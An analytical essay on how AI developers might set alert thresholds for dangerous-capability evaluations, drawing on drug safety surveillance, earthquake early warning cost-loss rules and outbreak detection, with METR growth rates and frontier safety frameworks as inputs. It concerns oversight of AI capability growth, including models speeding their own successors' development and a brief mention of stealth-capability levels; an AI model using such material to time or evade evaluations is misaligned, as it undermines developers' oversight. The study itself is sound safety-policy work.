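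In drug safety, the delay depends on how many people have taken the medicine. If a reaction affects one patient in 10,000, the chance that none of *n* patients has it is (1 − 1/10,000)^*n*. This chance falls to 5 percent at *n* ≈ 30,000, so a regulator needs about 30,000 patients to be 95 percent sure of seeing at least one case. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three, which gives the number of patients needed as three divided by the risk. If 5,000 new patients start the drug each month, the first case will very probably occur within six months.

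Someone also has to report the reaction. If doctors report only 6 percent of reactions, the median in Hazell and Shakir's review, the regulator needs about 500,000 patients to be 95 percent sure of receiving a single report. At 5,000 patients a month, that takes more than eight years, and by then about 50 patients will have suffered the reaction. A bestselling drug would reach 500,000 patients much sooner. But one report is seldom enough, and the regulator needs about a million patients to be equally sure of receiving three. The further delay between a signal and a withdrawal begins only after those reports arrive.

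A drug-safety warning comes too late for the first patients who are hurt and gives lead time only to people who have not yet taken the drug. The more slowly a drug sells, the longer the regulator waits for evidence, but the fewer people are at risk in the meantime.

### The buffer for an AI model

An AI developer's problem looks more like the outbreak than the earthquake, because what it monitors keeps growing between readings. Suppose a developer tests its models every *I* months. In the worst case, its best model passes the alert threshold the day after a test, and the developer doesn't find out for another *I* months. It then needs *A* months to assess the result and *S* months to get safeguards ready. If ability doubles every *T* months throughout, it grows over the whole delay by a factor of

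*G* = 2^((*I* + *A* + *S*)/*T*).

For the safeguards to be ready in time, the alert threshold can't be higher than the capability threshold divided by *G*.

Estimating how much time a warning gives requires a measure of ability that grows at a known rate. The best-known candidate is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. METR's tasks are mostly in software. In METR's original data, released in March 2025, the time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025 (METR, 2026). METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

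Suppose the developer tests every three months, takes one month to assess the result and needs four months to prepare safeguards. Over those eight months, the time horizon grows 2.2-fold at the older rate and 4.7-fold at the newer one. The alert threshold should therefore be about 45 percent of the capability threshold at the older rate and 21 percent at the newer one. A developer that chose 45 percent in early 2025 and kept both that threshold and its tests unchanged would now get its alert too late.

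| Delays, in months (tests + assessment + safeguards) | Alert threshold, doubling every 7 months | Alert threshold, doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 + 1 + 4 | 45% | 21% |
| 6 + 1 + 4 | 34% | 12% |
| 1 + 1 + 4 | 55% | 31% |
| 3 + 1 + 0 | 67% | 46% |

To illustrate the percentages, suppose a danger begins at a time horizon of 100 hours. Kinniment and colleagues found that public models reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks. The best of these models would have triggered an alert set at 21 hours but would be far below one set at 45 hours.

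This calculation is only an illustration, because Google doesn't define its critical levels in hours of human work, and dangerous abilities may not grow at the same rate as the time horizon. It also assumes that tests detect an ability as soon as it appears. Bova and colleagues' model suggests that tests often detect abilities late, in which case the alert threshold should be even lower.

The last row of the table assumes that a developer has its safeguards ready beforehand. At the newer rate, this lets it set the alert at more than twice the level it otherwise could, a bigger improvement than it would get from testing every month. This isn't always possible, because a developer may not know in advance which safeguards a new ability calls for. Google says in its framework that it may settle on specific measures only when a model reaches the relevant level. For those measures, at least part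 of the preparation time comes after the alert.

Unlike a seismologist, a developer can also stop the growth. If it stops training stronger models as soon as a test triggers the alert, the buffer has to cover only the three months between tests, and the alert threshold can rise to 56 percent. The smaller buffer is safe only if the developer does stop, even if its competitors do not.

### How far to trust the growth rate

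The doubling time seems to be the most robust part of METR's measure. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, which would put the growth over eight months between 4.1-fold and 5.5-fold. The reanalysis did not test for one possible bias, that METR may have recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks.

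The time horizons themselves are less certain, because a consistent error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That error cancels out if a developer uses the same tasks to place both the model and the capability threshold, but not if the threshold comes from elsewhere, such as an expert's estimate that a certain attack takes a skilled team 200 hours.

Multiplying task length by the same factor also does not always add the same amount of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks. The models found tasks that take a person 30 minutes hardly more difficult than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside the range of 2 to 30 minutes, difficulty rose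 by a fairly steady amount each time the human time doubled, so a buffer expressed as a percentage makes more sense for long tasks than for short ones.

It is unclear whether dangerous abilities grow as fast as software skills. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by the research group Epoch AI, found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers have targeted these fields, and computers can check the answers, which makes it easier to train models on them. Judgment seems to lag behind. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a part of METR's update in which models had to design new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful.

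By this reasoning, the faster doubling time is probably a better guide to hacking than to most other dangers, because an attack on a practice network clearly succeeds or fails. It is a weaker guide to biology, where a model's advice may need weeks of laboratory testing before anyone knows whether it was good. A developer would then need a different buffer for each danger, and for some dangers it has no growth rate to put into the formula.

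*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that the trend is misleading even for software and research. It compares the trend with data that OpenAI and Google have published on how AI performs in their own work. At 80 percent reliability, the time horizons that Naam projects from METR's data are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly than the trend between June and October 2026.

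If Naam is right about growth, a buffer based on the 3.6-month figure is wider than necessary. But his comparison relies on converting scores from another index into time horizons, so some of the gap may come from the conversion. Also, 80 percent reliability is a standard for employees. An attacker who can try the same thing on a hundred targets may be satisfied with a tool that works one time in ten, so the test results that make models look more capable may be more relevant to misuse.

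### From fixed intervals to judgment

Developers once specified the interval between tests more exactly than any other part of the delay. Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from September 2023, called for tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute and every three months. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in training methods. OpenAI's first *Preparedness Framework*, from December 2023, called for tests after a twofold increase. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, aimed for tests after every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model.

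A compute trigger keeps up with a company's growth, because a company that scales up twice as fast reaches the trigger in half the time. It misses improvements that need little computing power, such as better tools or prompting, but a calendar rule catches those. Together, the two rules set the maximum for *I* needed to calculate a buffer.

The current rules are looser. Anthropic's Risk Reports can be six months apart, and Google sets no fixed interval.

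The shift is reasonable because fixed intervals led to rushed tests at Anthropic, and fully assessing a model that has barely changed takes time that evaluators could spend on better elicitation. But a developer without a maximum interval can't know whether its buffer is wide enough. In the example above, testing every six months instead of every three lowers the alert threshold from 21 percent of the capability threshold to 12 percent.

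Under Google's framework, when a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the critical level. If the model still seems far away and the risk acceptable, the response may include changing the alert threshold. That is sensible when the old threshold was too cautious. But if the assessment is wrong, raising the threshold uses up the time the alert was supposed to provide.

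### Jumps between models

Progress comes in steps as new models arrive, but the formula treats it as smooth. A company's buffer has to cover the gap in capability between one of its models and the next. If a new model brings four months of progress at once, it exceeds the three months that a developer with quarterly tests has allowed for.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, for example, came out two and a half months apart. METR estimated a time horizon of about 5 hours for Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). That is a 2.4-fold increase, while a doubling time of 3.6 months would give a 1.6-fold increase over the same period.

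Suppose a developer's last test found a model just under the alert threshold, and its next model is 2.4 times as capable. Capability then grows another 2.6-fold during the five months of assessment and preparation. The combined increase is 6.3-fold, so the alert threshold should have been at 16 percent instead of 21. To set the threshold, a developer could use the largest jump between models it has seen so far, perhaps with a margin added because the next jump may be larger.

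But Cotra, who works at METR, warns against taking the 12 hours literally. METR had few very long tasks, the model had nearly saturated the set, and the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. If the true value was near 5.3 hours, there was hardly a jump. The interval is also much wider than the 4.7-fold buffer in the example, so a developer relying on that measure alone might have been unable to tell whether the model had just reached the alert threshold or had already passed the capability threshold. METR's November update added much longer tasks, which should help until models saturate those too.

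### Models at work before release

A test before release may come too late for a danger that begins inside the company. Staff can use a model for months before the public does, and if the company puts off a full assessment until release, those months add to the delay. In the example, two months of internal use would extend the delay from eight months to ten and lower the alert threshold from 21 percent to about 15 percent.

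For misuse, Google requires safeguards on how people use a model only for outside release. For the AI-research levels, it also requires them for high-risk internal use, but not for further development, so it can keep training a model that has reached one of these levels. Protection against theft is supposed to be adequate in either case. Google also uses its own research speed as evidence of what its models can do, because it reasons that no outsider is likely to put much more effort into using them for AI research than it does.

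Internal use can also change the growth rate on which the buffer depends, if models help build their successors. METR examined this at Anthropic in the fall of 2026. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR's main finding was that capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to research probably accounted for most of the increase.

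That range greatly affects how large the buffer should be. Doubling the growth rate squares the growth factor over a fixed delay. If the same speed-up applied to the older seven-month doubling time, the 2.2-fold growth over eight months would become 4.9-fold. Growth would be 2.8-fold at the low end of the range and almost 11-fold at the high end, so the alert threshold could belong anywhere from 9 to 36 percent of the capability threshold.

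People outside Anthropic can do little to narrow this down. METR was free to publish its broadest conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the details could speed up other developers. Even METR and Anthropic's researchers, who saw the evidence, were still quite unsure how to interpret it.

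## Setting the alert threshold by the cost of being wrong

The right alert threshold depends on how much harm a false alert does compared with a missed one. *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy* (Minson, Baltay and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a print shop whose presses jam in strong shaking, causing $1,000 of damage. A warning lets the shop stop the presses in time, at a cost of $200 in lost work. If only one alert in ten comes before a damaging earthquake, the shop spends $2,000 on ten stoppages to save $1,000. If five in ten do, the same $2,000 saves $5,000. The shop breaks even when one alert in five is correct.

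The general rule follows from the same comparison. Suppose that a protective action costs *A*, that it prevents damage of *D*, and that the damage will happen with probability *p* if nobody acts. Doing nothing costs *pD* on average, and acting costs *A*. It is worth acting when *pD* is greater than *A*, which means when

*p* > *A*/*D* = 1/*r*.

The false-alert tolerance, *r*, is the cost of the preventable damage divided by the cost of the action. For the print shop *r* is 5, so it should stop the presses whenever the chance of damage is above 20 percent. If *r* is 1 or less, a warning is useless, because the action costs at least as much as the damage.

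### Why a perfect forecast still misses most of the damage

The obvious threshold for an earthquake alert is the level of shaking that does damage. To test it, Minson and colleagues imagined an impossibly good system that is given an earthquake's final size and extent the moment the earthquake begins. The system uses these to calculate the typical shaking at any distance, but it can't predict how far the shaking at a particular place will depart from that. Past recordings show that this scatter is about a factor of two, so roughly one time in six the ground shakes more than twice as hard as forecast.

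There are too few recordings of strong shaking to measure such a system's accuracy directly, so Minson and colleagues simulated it. They modeled shaking in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Sacramento and Bakersfield from 480,000 years of simulated California earthquakes, with about 40 million ruptures between magnitude 4 and 8. They also simulated ten million earthquakes in random places to check that the results did not depend on the local faults. For each earthquake, they calculated the expected shaking, drew an "actual" value at random from the scatter around it, and recorded whether the alert was correct, false or missed. The proportions of correct, false and missed alerts were similar for all four cities and for the random set.

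Suppose damage begins when ground acceleration reaches 20 percent of gravity, and the system sends an alert only when it expects at least that much. In the random set, it missed 72 percent of the damaging earthquakes. False alerts were a smaller problem, making up 31 percent of all alerts.

The system misses so many because small earthquakes are so common. One step down in magnitude brings ten times as many earthquakes but only halves the shaking. Take a place at a distance where a magnitude 7 typically shakes the ground at exactly 20 percent of gravity. Those two proportions and the factor-of-two scatter give these rough numbers:

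| Magnitude | Earthquakes | Expected shaking | Earthquakes that do damage | Alert? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 10 | 20% of gravity | 5 | Yes |
| 6 | 100 | 10% | 16 | No |
| 5 | 1,000 | 5% | 23 | No |
| 4 | 10,000 | 2.5% | 14 | No |

The system correctly alerts for five damaging earthquakes and misses 53. Very few magnitude 5 earthquakes do damage at this distance, but they are so common that together they do damage more often than the magnitude 7s. The full simulation, which covers all distances and earthquakes up to magnitude 8, gives a less lopsided result, but the imbalance has the same cause.

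### What each threshold saves

Lowering the alert threshold catches more of these earthquakes at the price of more false alerts. To compare thresholds, Minson and colleagues add up the costs. With a warning system, a user pays *A* for every alert, correct or false, and *D* for every missed one. Without a system, the user pays *D* for every damaging earthquake. The cost reduction, the share of the preventable losses that the system saves, is then

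CR = (1 − (*f* + 1)/*r*)/(*m* + 1),

where *f* is the number of false alerts for each correct one and *m* is the number of missed alerts for each correct one. The formula is easier to read in terms of two shares. The system catches 1/(*m* + 1) of the damaging earthquakes, and 1/(*f* + 1) of its alerts are correct. The cost reduction is positive only if the share of correct alerts is greater than 1/*r*.

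When the alert threshold equals the damage level, *f* is 31/69, or 0.45, and *m* is 72/28, or 2.57. For a user with *r* = 100, the cost reduction is (1 − 1.45/100)/3.57, or 28 percent. The next table applies the formula to other thresholds and users, for damage that begins at 20 percent of gravity.

| Alert when the chance of damage is at least | Damaging earthquakes caught | Alerts that are false | Saving, *r* = 100 | Saving, *r* = 5 | Saving, *r* = 2 |
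|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | 6% | 2% | 2% | 1% |
| 50% (the damage level) | 28% | 31% | 28% | 20% | 8% |
| 10% | 73% | 70% | 71% | 24% | −49% |
| 5% | 84% | 79% | 80% | 4% | −116% |

A user with *r* = 100 does best in the bottom row, saving 80 percent even though 79 percent of the alerts are false. Under the rule, this user's threshold should be even lower, at 1 percent. For a user with *r* = 2, the same alerts produce a saving of −116 percent, which means the user pays more than twice what the earthquakes alone would have cost.

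The print shop, with *r* = 5, does fairly well with a threshold of 10 or 50 percent, on either side of its ideal of 20. At 5 percent it still saves a little, because 21 percent of its alerts are correct, just above the one in five that it needs. But the extra alerts from lowering the threshold from 10 percent to 5 are correct less than a tenth of the time, and they cancel most of the savings from the other alerts. So a warning system can save money overall even when its threshold is badly set.

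Even a system with no false or missed alerts couldn't cut the print shop's earthquake losses by more than 80 percent, since the shop would still lose $200 in every damaging earthquake. Early warning therefore most helps people who can protect themselves with little loss or effort. Getting under a desk takes a few seconds, and according to Science News' *False alarms may be a necessary part of earthquake early warnings*, the seismologist Richard Allen estimates that a few seconds of warning can more than halve injuries. Seismologists have since also used the formula to compare detection methods. *Real-Time Seismic Intensity Measurements Prediction for Earthquake Early Warning* (Cheng, Peng and Chen, 2023) describes a comparison in which two newer algorithms usually scored higher than an older one because they had fewer missed alerts.

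### How low ShakeAlert goes

Data from real earthquakes also support a low threshold. Saunders, Minson and Baltay Sundstrom (2022), in *How low should we alert?*, used shaking maps of 143 West Coast earthquakes between magnitude 5.0 and 7.3. They found that if ShakeAlert sends alerts only where it predicts the level of shaking people want to know about, the alert area is too small, even when it estimates the earthquake's magnitude and location correctly. Without assigning costs, they looked for thresholds that gave the most correct alerts while keeping most unneeded ones to places where people would probably still feel some shaking. The same thresholds also gave the longest warnings.

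ShakeAlert leaves the delivery of alerts to apps, phone companies and government channels, each with its own thresholds. Each threshold has two parts, the earthquake's estimated magnitude and the shaking expected at the user's location. The shaking is given on the Modified Mercalli scale, which describes what people notice, with 3 being weak, 4 light, 5 moderate and 6 strong. *ShakeAlert Version 3, Expected Performance in Large Earthquakes* (McGuire, Ulberg and colleagues, 2025) gives the main thresholds, and the State of California's *Earthquake Warning California* lists the same figures for the MyShake app and the emergency alerts.

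| Alert | Minimum magnitude | Minimum expected shaking |
|---|---|---|
| MyShake app | 4.5 | 3 |
| Android "Be Aware" | 4.5 | 3 |
| Wireless Emergency Alerts, which the government sends to all phones in an area | 5.0 | 4 |
| Android "Take Action" | 4.5 | 5 |

All of these are below level 6, the shaking that ShakeAlert mainly exists to warn of. Los Angeles lowered the threshold for its own app from light to weak shaking after the app sent no alert for two large earthquakes in July 2019, according to the Los Angeles Times' *2 quakes in 2 days, no warning from ShakeAlertLA* (2019). The earthquakes struck near Ridgecrest, 125 miles north of Los Angeles, and ShakeAlert had forecast only weak shaking in the city.

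A low threshold also sends alerts to many people who feel no shaking. In June 2026, a magnitude 5.6 earthquake in Mendocino County set off alerts to well over a million people, and most of the recipients in the San Francisco Bay Area felt nothing. ABC7 San Francisco's *Why Bay Area residents received alerts for Mendocino quake* (2026) quotes Robert de Groot of the US Geological Survey (USGS), explaining that the low threshold gives people near the epicenter more time. If such alerts make people less willing to take cover next time, that should count as part of the harm of a false alert, but it is much harder to measure than a lost minute of work.

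McGuire and colleagues found that ShakeAlert's operators could reduce false alerts by raising the minimum magnitude for an alert to about 5.5, with almost no effect on warnings for large earthquakes. The system's first magnitude estimate for a large earthquake is usually above 5.5 already, and most alerts with a lower estimate are for earthquakes that do no damage.

Raising the minimum shaking for an alert does far more harm. ShakeAlert expects light shaking as far as 100 kilometers from the epicenter once the estimated magnitude reaches 5.6, often in the first alert. It doesn't expect moderate shaking that far away until the estimate reaches about 6.7, which usually takes another 5 to 10 seconds. People need 5 to 15 seconds to take cover. Google's decision to reserve its loud alarm for moderate shaking makes sense if the threshold depends on the harm a wrong alert would do, because waking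 someone is more disruptive than sending a silent notification. But the people who most need the alarm may get it too late to take cover.

### Matching the threshold to the action

The same forecast can justify one action but not another. An emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor costs more than $250 million, so Minson and colleagues doubt that early warning suits nuclear plants. Stopping a train is less disruptive than shutting down a reactor but more disruptive than having a person take cover under a desk. Japan's bullet trains stopped for 100 alerts in the first 20 years of their warning system. The track had bent in only two of those cases, and neither was dangerous.

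Minson, Cochran and colleagues studied BART, the Bay Area's commuter railway, in *A Framework for Evaluating Earthquake Early Warning for an Infrastructure Network*. If trains stopped whenever ShakeAlert forecast at least a third of the shaking that damages track, they would stop about once a year, and 78 percent of the stops would be unnecessary. Trains could instead stop only when sensors along the track recorded damaging shaking. In the researchers' model, stopping on a forecast could outperform the sensors only if the expected loss from running over a mile of damaged track was at least about 800 times the cost of a stop. Even at that ratio, the alert threshold had to be two-thirds of the damaging level rather than a third. When false alerts are expensive, using better sensors may help more than lowering the threshold.

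BART avoids choosing a single threshold by taking a less disruptive action on weak evidence and a more disruptive one only when it knows more. Its trains first slow down when an alert arrives. If the earthquake turns out to be small, they return to normal speed within five minutes. If it is large, they stop or move slowly to the next station while staff inspect the track.

An AI developer could do the same. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a model has triggered an alert and, if it really has passed a capability threshold, releasing it with its current safeguards would cause $300 million of damage.

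| Action | Cost (invented) | *r* | Worth taking when the chance of danger is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run a deeper evaluation | $3 million | 100 | 1% |
| Release only to vetted users | $30 million | 10 | 10% |
| Delay the release | $100 million | 3 | 33% |

A developer with only one threshold would have to either delay releases on weak evidence or ignore a 20 percent chance of danger until it reached 33 percent. With three thresholds, it can take inexpensive precautions when the probability is low.

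Unlike the other two actions, the deeper evaluation prevents harm only if it finds the danger and the developer then acts. Suppose it finds a real danger 80 percent of the time, never raises a false alarm, and leads to a delay whenever it finds something. If the model is dangerous, the evaluation saves, on average, 80 percent of the difference between $300 million and the $100 million cost of the delay, or $160 million. It is therefore worth running when the probability of danger is above 3/160, or about 2 percent, instead of 1 percent.

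With these numbers, delaying the release immediately instead of testing first makes sense only once the chance of danger reaches 69 percent. A good second test lets a developer respond to weaker signals while delaying fewer releases. This works only if the test is as good as assumed and finishes before the planned release.

### Google's levels as a cost comparison

Google has a similar arrangement, but its tiers differ in both probability and severity. Its alert thresholds concern how likely a model is to reach a critical level soon, while the step from a tracked level to a critical one mostly concerns how bad the harm would be. Under the cost rule, less severe harm means a smaller *D*, which justifies only less burdensome actions at the same probability. Google's requirements fit that pattern. A model at either level needs an assessment of the risk that remains after safeguards. A model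 at a critical level also needs a safety case, which is a reasoned argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and Google recommends a level of security against theft for it.

Google openly weighs the harm from a stolen model against lost innovation in setting those security levels, though without numbers. It uses a scale from the research institute RAND, on which higher levels are stricter. For cyberattacks it recommends a little more than level 2, reasoning that automated defenses could limit the damage from a stolen model and that stricter security would slow innovation too much. For a model that could fully automate AI research, it recommends level 4 despite "substantial innovation costs," because the model's theft could be catastrophic.

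The probabilities are harder to find. Google's tracked level for stealth and OpenAI's August 2026 finding about Astra both depend on what the company cannot rule out. If staff take that phrase to mean a 5 percent chance, the threshold suits actions with *r* above 20. If they take it to mean 0.1 percent, it suits only actions with *r* above 1,000. Two people could follow the same framework and disagree about whether a model has reached the level.

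### Probabilities that nobody has measured

Seismologists know how much shaking varies because they have a large database of recordings. No such record links an AI model's test scores to the chance that it can do severe harm. *When Should the Fire Alarm Go Off*, a forum post that derives an optimal alarm threshold from costs and probabilities, lists the estimates that even a perfectly rational person can get wrong, and an AI developer could easily get all of them wrong. They are the relative costs of false alarms and missed dangers, how common the danger is, and how much the sensor's readings vary when the danger is present and when it is absent.

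But a developer can use the rule without a precise probability, as long as it knows whether the probability is above or below the threshold. If experts' estimates in the invented example run from 5 to 50 percent, all of them support the deeper evaluation. The experts would still disagree about limiting the release to vetted users, which is worthwhile only above 10 percent. The rule is therefore most reliable for actions with little downside, where rough estimates are good enough, and least reliable for those with large downsides, which developers most want to get right.

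Declining to estimate a probability doesn't avoid the problem either. A company that delays a release only when danger is more likely than not is acting as if the delay were half as bad as the damage it would prevent. The company may never have compared the two, but its threshold makes sense only if that ratio is roughly right.

Seismologists have another method for users who can't put a price on damage. In *What to expect when you are expecting earthquake early warning*, Minson, Cochran and colleagues (2022) propose choosing a target, such as warning people of at least 95 percent of the occurrences of a given level of shaking, and setting the threshold to meet it. This would be attractive for AI, since a developer and its critics might agree on a target more easily than on the price of a biological attack. But the method still requires data, and no developer knows what share of crossings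 its tests miss.

### When one party pays and another is harmed

The print shop pays for both the stoppages and the jams, so it has good reason to find the right threshold. An AI developer pays for a delayed release, but most of the damage from a dangerous one would fall on other people. If the developer in the invented example expects to bear only a tenth of the $300 million, through lawsuits and lost customers, its *r* for the deeper evaluation falls from 100 to 10. It would then run the evaluation only if the chance of danger were above 10 percent. Its *r* for delaying the release falls to 0.3, so it would not delay even if it were certain the model was dangerous.

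The best reply is that the developer doesn't bear the whole cost of a delay either. Customers who could have used the model for medicine or for defending their networks also lose by waiting. If their losses came to another $50 million, *r* for society as a whole would be 2 instead of 3, and the delay would be worthwhile only if the chance of danger were above 50 percent. A developer that considers only its own interests could in principle be too cautious as well as too bold.

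This reply is fair for delays but much weaker for evaluations, because the developer bears almost all the cost and others get most of the benefit. It is also weaker for the worst harms. A company can't lose more than it is worth, so beyond a certain point extra damage doesn't change its calculation.

Competition lowers *r* further. *D* counts only the damage that the action prevents, and one company's delay prevents little if a rival is about to release a similar model. Google says in its framework that some safeguards do much less good for society unless other developers adopt them, and it may accept more risk in its own models if comparable public models have weaker safeguards. Even if each company reasons this way correctly, the result can be bad for everyone. If three companies have equally dangerous models, a delay by any one of them may prevent too little damage to be justified, although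 a joint delay would be well worth it.

The USGS licenses the companies that deliver earthquake alerts and, together with state emergency agencies, sets limits within which each operator chooses its threshold. McGuire and colleagues point out that operators may still choose to pass on only the alerts for moderate shaking, which often come too late to help, even in large earthquakes. A regulator that set similar limits for AI developers would have to check that the thresholds within those limits allowed enough time to act.

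### Losses too large for a ratio

If the possible damage is large enough, the rule seems to justify any precaution at any probability. Suppose a model could contribute to a catastrophe costing $10 trillion, and delaying its release costs $100 million. Then *r* is 100,000, and the developer should delay if the chance of catastrophe is above one in 100,000. No test could show that a strong model's risk is below that line, so the developer would have to delay every model indefinitely, and the threshold would no longer distinguish between models.

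Part of the trouble is that the ratio counts all the damage from a catastrophe, when it should count only the damage an alert would prevent. A three-month delay prevents the catastrophe only if the safeguards built during the delay would stop it and nobody else releases a similar model before they are ready. If the chance of both is one in a thousand, the expected preventable damage is $10 billion, *r* is 100 and the threshold returns to 1 percent. The same reasoning makes sense of the doubts about early warning for nuclear plants. A reactor accident could cost far more than a $250 million shutdown, so early warning is a poor investment only if shutting down a few seconds sooner would prevent little of that damage.

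This correction doesn't fix a deeper problem, which is that the rule relies on averaging. The print shop can accept a bad decision in one earthquake because the rule will leave it better off over many. A loss that ends the series leaves no later decisions to make up for it, and people may reasonably pay more to avoid such a loss than its average cost would justify. For such harms, a developer or regulator could first set a maximum acceptable probability, then use costs only to choose the cheapest safeguards that stay below it. Somebody would still have to decide how much safety is worth, but they could do it before there was a finished model and a launch date.

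## Telling a real signal from chance

The cost rule sets how likely a danger must be before people act. To apply it, they must first judge whether a high reading reflects a real change or chance. Drug regulators and epidemiologists make this judgment about counts by working out what a normal count would be.

### Comparing a drug with all the others

Regulators seldom know how many people have taken a drug, and most reactions go unreported, so they can't calculate how often a reaction occurs. Instead, they compare the reports about one drug with the reports about all the others, a method called disproportionality analysis. Suppose a database contains these reports:

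| | Liver failure | Other events | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug | 20 | 480 | 500 |
| All other drugs | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Liver failure appears in 4 percent of the drug's reports and 1 percent of the others. The proportional reporting ratio, or PRR, is therefore

PRR = (20/500) / (1,000/100,000) = 4.

*Factors Affecting the Timing of Signal Detection of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hashiguchi, Imai and colleagues, 2015) gives the common rule for calling such a ratio a signal. The PRR must be above 2, there must be at least three cases, and chi-squared must be above 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts are from those expected if the drug made no difference, which in this example would be about 5 reports of liver failure among the drug's 500. The actual 20 give a chi-squared of about 45, while chance alone produces a value above 4 less than one time in 20. Two reports out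 of 50 would also give a PRR of 4, but they would fail the three-case minimum.

The three-case minimum is a crude protection against small numbers, and Bayesian shrinkage is a more gradual one. Analysts start by assuming that most drugs have a ratio near 1 for most events, and they let the estimate move away from 1 only as reports accumulate. A simple version adds 0.5 to both the observed and the expected number of reports. If analysts expected 0.1 reports and received one, the raw ratio is 10, but the adjusted ratio is 1.5/0.6, or 2.5. If they expected 10 and received 100, the raw ratio is still 10, but the adjusted ratio is 9.6. The World Health Organization (WHO) and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) both use methods of this kind. Analysts usually also require the low end of the estimate's uncertainty range to reach a minimum. *Real world pharmacovigilance study of FDA adverse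 event reporting system events* sets that minimum at a ratio of 1 for the WHO's measure and 2 for the FDA's.

Passing these tests shows that a drug has an unusual pattern of reports, but not that it causes the reaction. People who take it may already have an illness that damages the liver. The PRR is also based on reports rather than patients, so it can change when nobody's risk does. Suppose a news story about headaches prompts patients to send in 1,500 headache reports about the drug, raising its total from 500 to 2,000. The 20 liver failure reports are now a smaller share of the total, so the PRR falls to 1 and the signal disappears.

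Publicity affects reporting. Hashiguchi and colleagues found that the median time between a reaction and its report fell from about 330 days to 16 after the FDA warned of severe liver injury from the antibiotic telithromycin.

Some analysts count a signal only if four different formulas agree, as in *Temporal and disproportionality analysis of vaccine-associated Guillain-Barré syndrome*, which covers 21 years of US vaccine reports. This reduces false signals that depend on the choice of formula. But all four formulas use the same reports, so their agreement doesn't protect against bias in those reports.

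Statistical methods don't always detect a problem first. The FDA issued its first advisory about pancreatitis from the diabetes drug exenatide in October 2007. In the data that Hashiguchi and colleagues analyzed, none of three common formulas produced a signal until 2008, and the proportional reporting ratio (PRR) did so only in the last quarter of that year. Similarly, every safety signal for COVID-19 vaccines that the European regulator's committee identified in 2021 came from traditional surveillance, mainly reports on individual patients, according to *The use of observed-to-expected analyses as a signal detection tool*, which was written from an industry perspective. Manufacturers had also compared observed and expected case counts for various conditions. Some of those ratios were high, but follow-up did not confirm a causal link for any of them.

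Many published signals get no such follow-up. *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021* looked for later research on 56 suspected reactions and found no study that confirmed any of them. For one of the reactions, a later study had found no link to the drug.

### Comparing a disease with its own past

Epidemiologists can often use a disease's own history as the baseline. Sixty flu cases in a week may be normal in January and alarming in July, so the baseline has to change with the season. England's public health agency has long used an outbreak-detection method named after the statistician Paddy Farrington. *Comparison of Statistical Algorithms for the Detection of Infectious Disease Outbreaks* (Enki, Garthwaite and colleagues, 2016) compares the original version with two successors.

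All three versions fit a curve to the weekly counts of the previous five years, allowing for the season and any long-term trend. They give less weight to unusually high weeks, because an old outbreak would otherwise raise the baseline and hide a new one. The curve gives an expected count for the current week and an upper limit, which analysts usually set so that a normal week would exceed it about one time in 200. The software then calculates

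exceedance score = (count − expected count) / (upper limit − expected count)

and flags the disease if the score is 1 or more. If the expected count is 40 and the limit is 60, a week with 70 cases scores 30/20, or 1.5. The software ignores diseases with fewer than five cases in the past four weeks.

To measure how well this works, Enki and colleagues needed data in which they knew where the outbreaks were. They took about 20 years of counts from England and Wales, separated the apparent outbreaks from the background, moved the outbreaks forward by a year and added them back to the background.

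| Version | Outbreaks detected | Weeks falsely flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 57% | 1.63% |
| Quasi-Poisson successor | 53% | 0.87% |
| Negative binomial successor | 51% | 0.76% |

The small differences in the last column matter because the test covered 959 diseases. An agency monitoring all of them would get about 16 false flags a week from the original version and seven or eight from its successors. The original gave too little weight to high past counts, which made its baseline too low. The successors raised fewer false alarms, but they missed a few more outbreaks and took about a week longer to detect those lasting 11 weeks or more.

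Many of the outbreaks lasted only one week, which helps explain why only half were detected. All three versions found more than 80 percent of outbreaks that lasted at least seven weeks. *Effectiveness of dynamic epidemic intelligence networks for early detection and intervention*, which pools results from many surveillance systems, reports an average detection rate of 91 percent. However, the rate for Ebola was only about 30 percent, and the studies differed so much that the average is a poor guide to how well any particular system performs.

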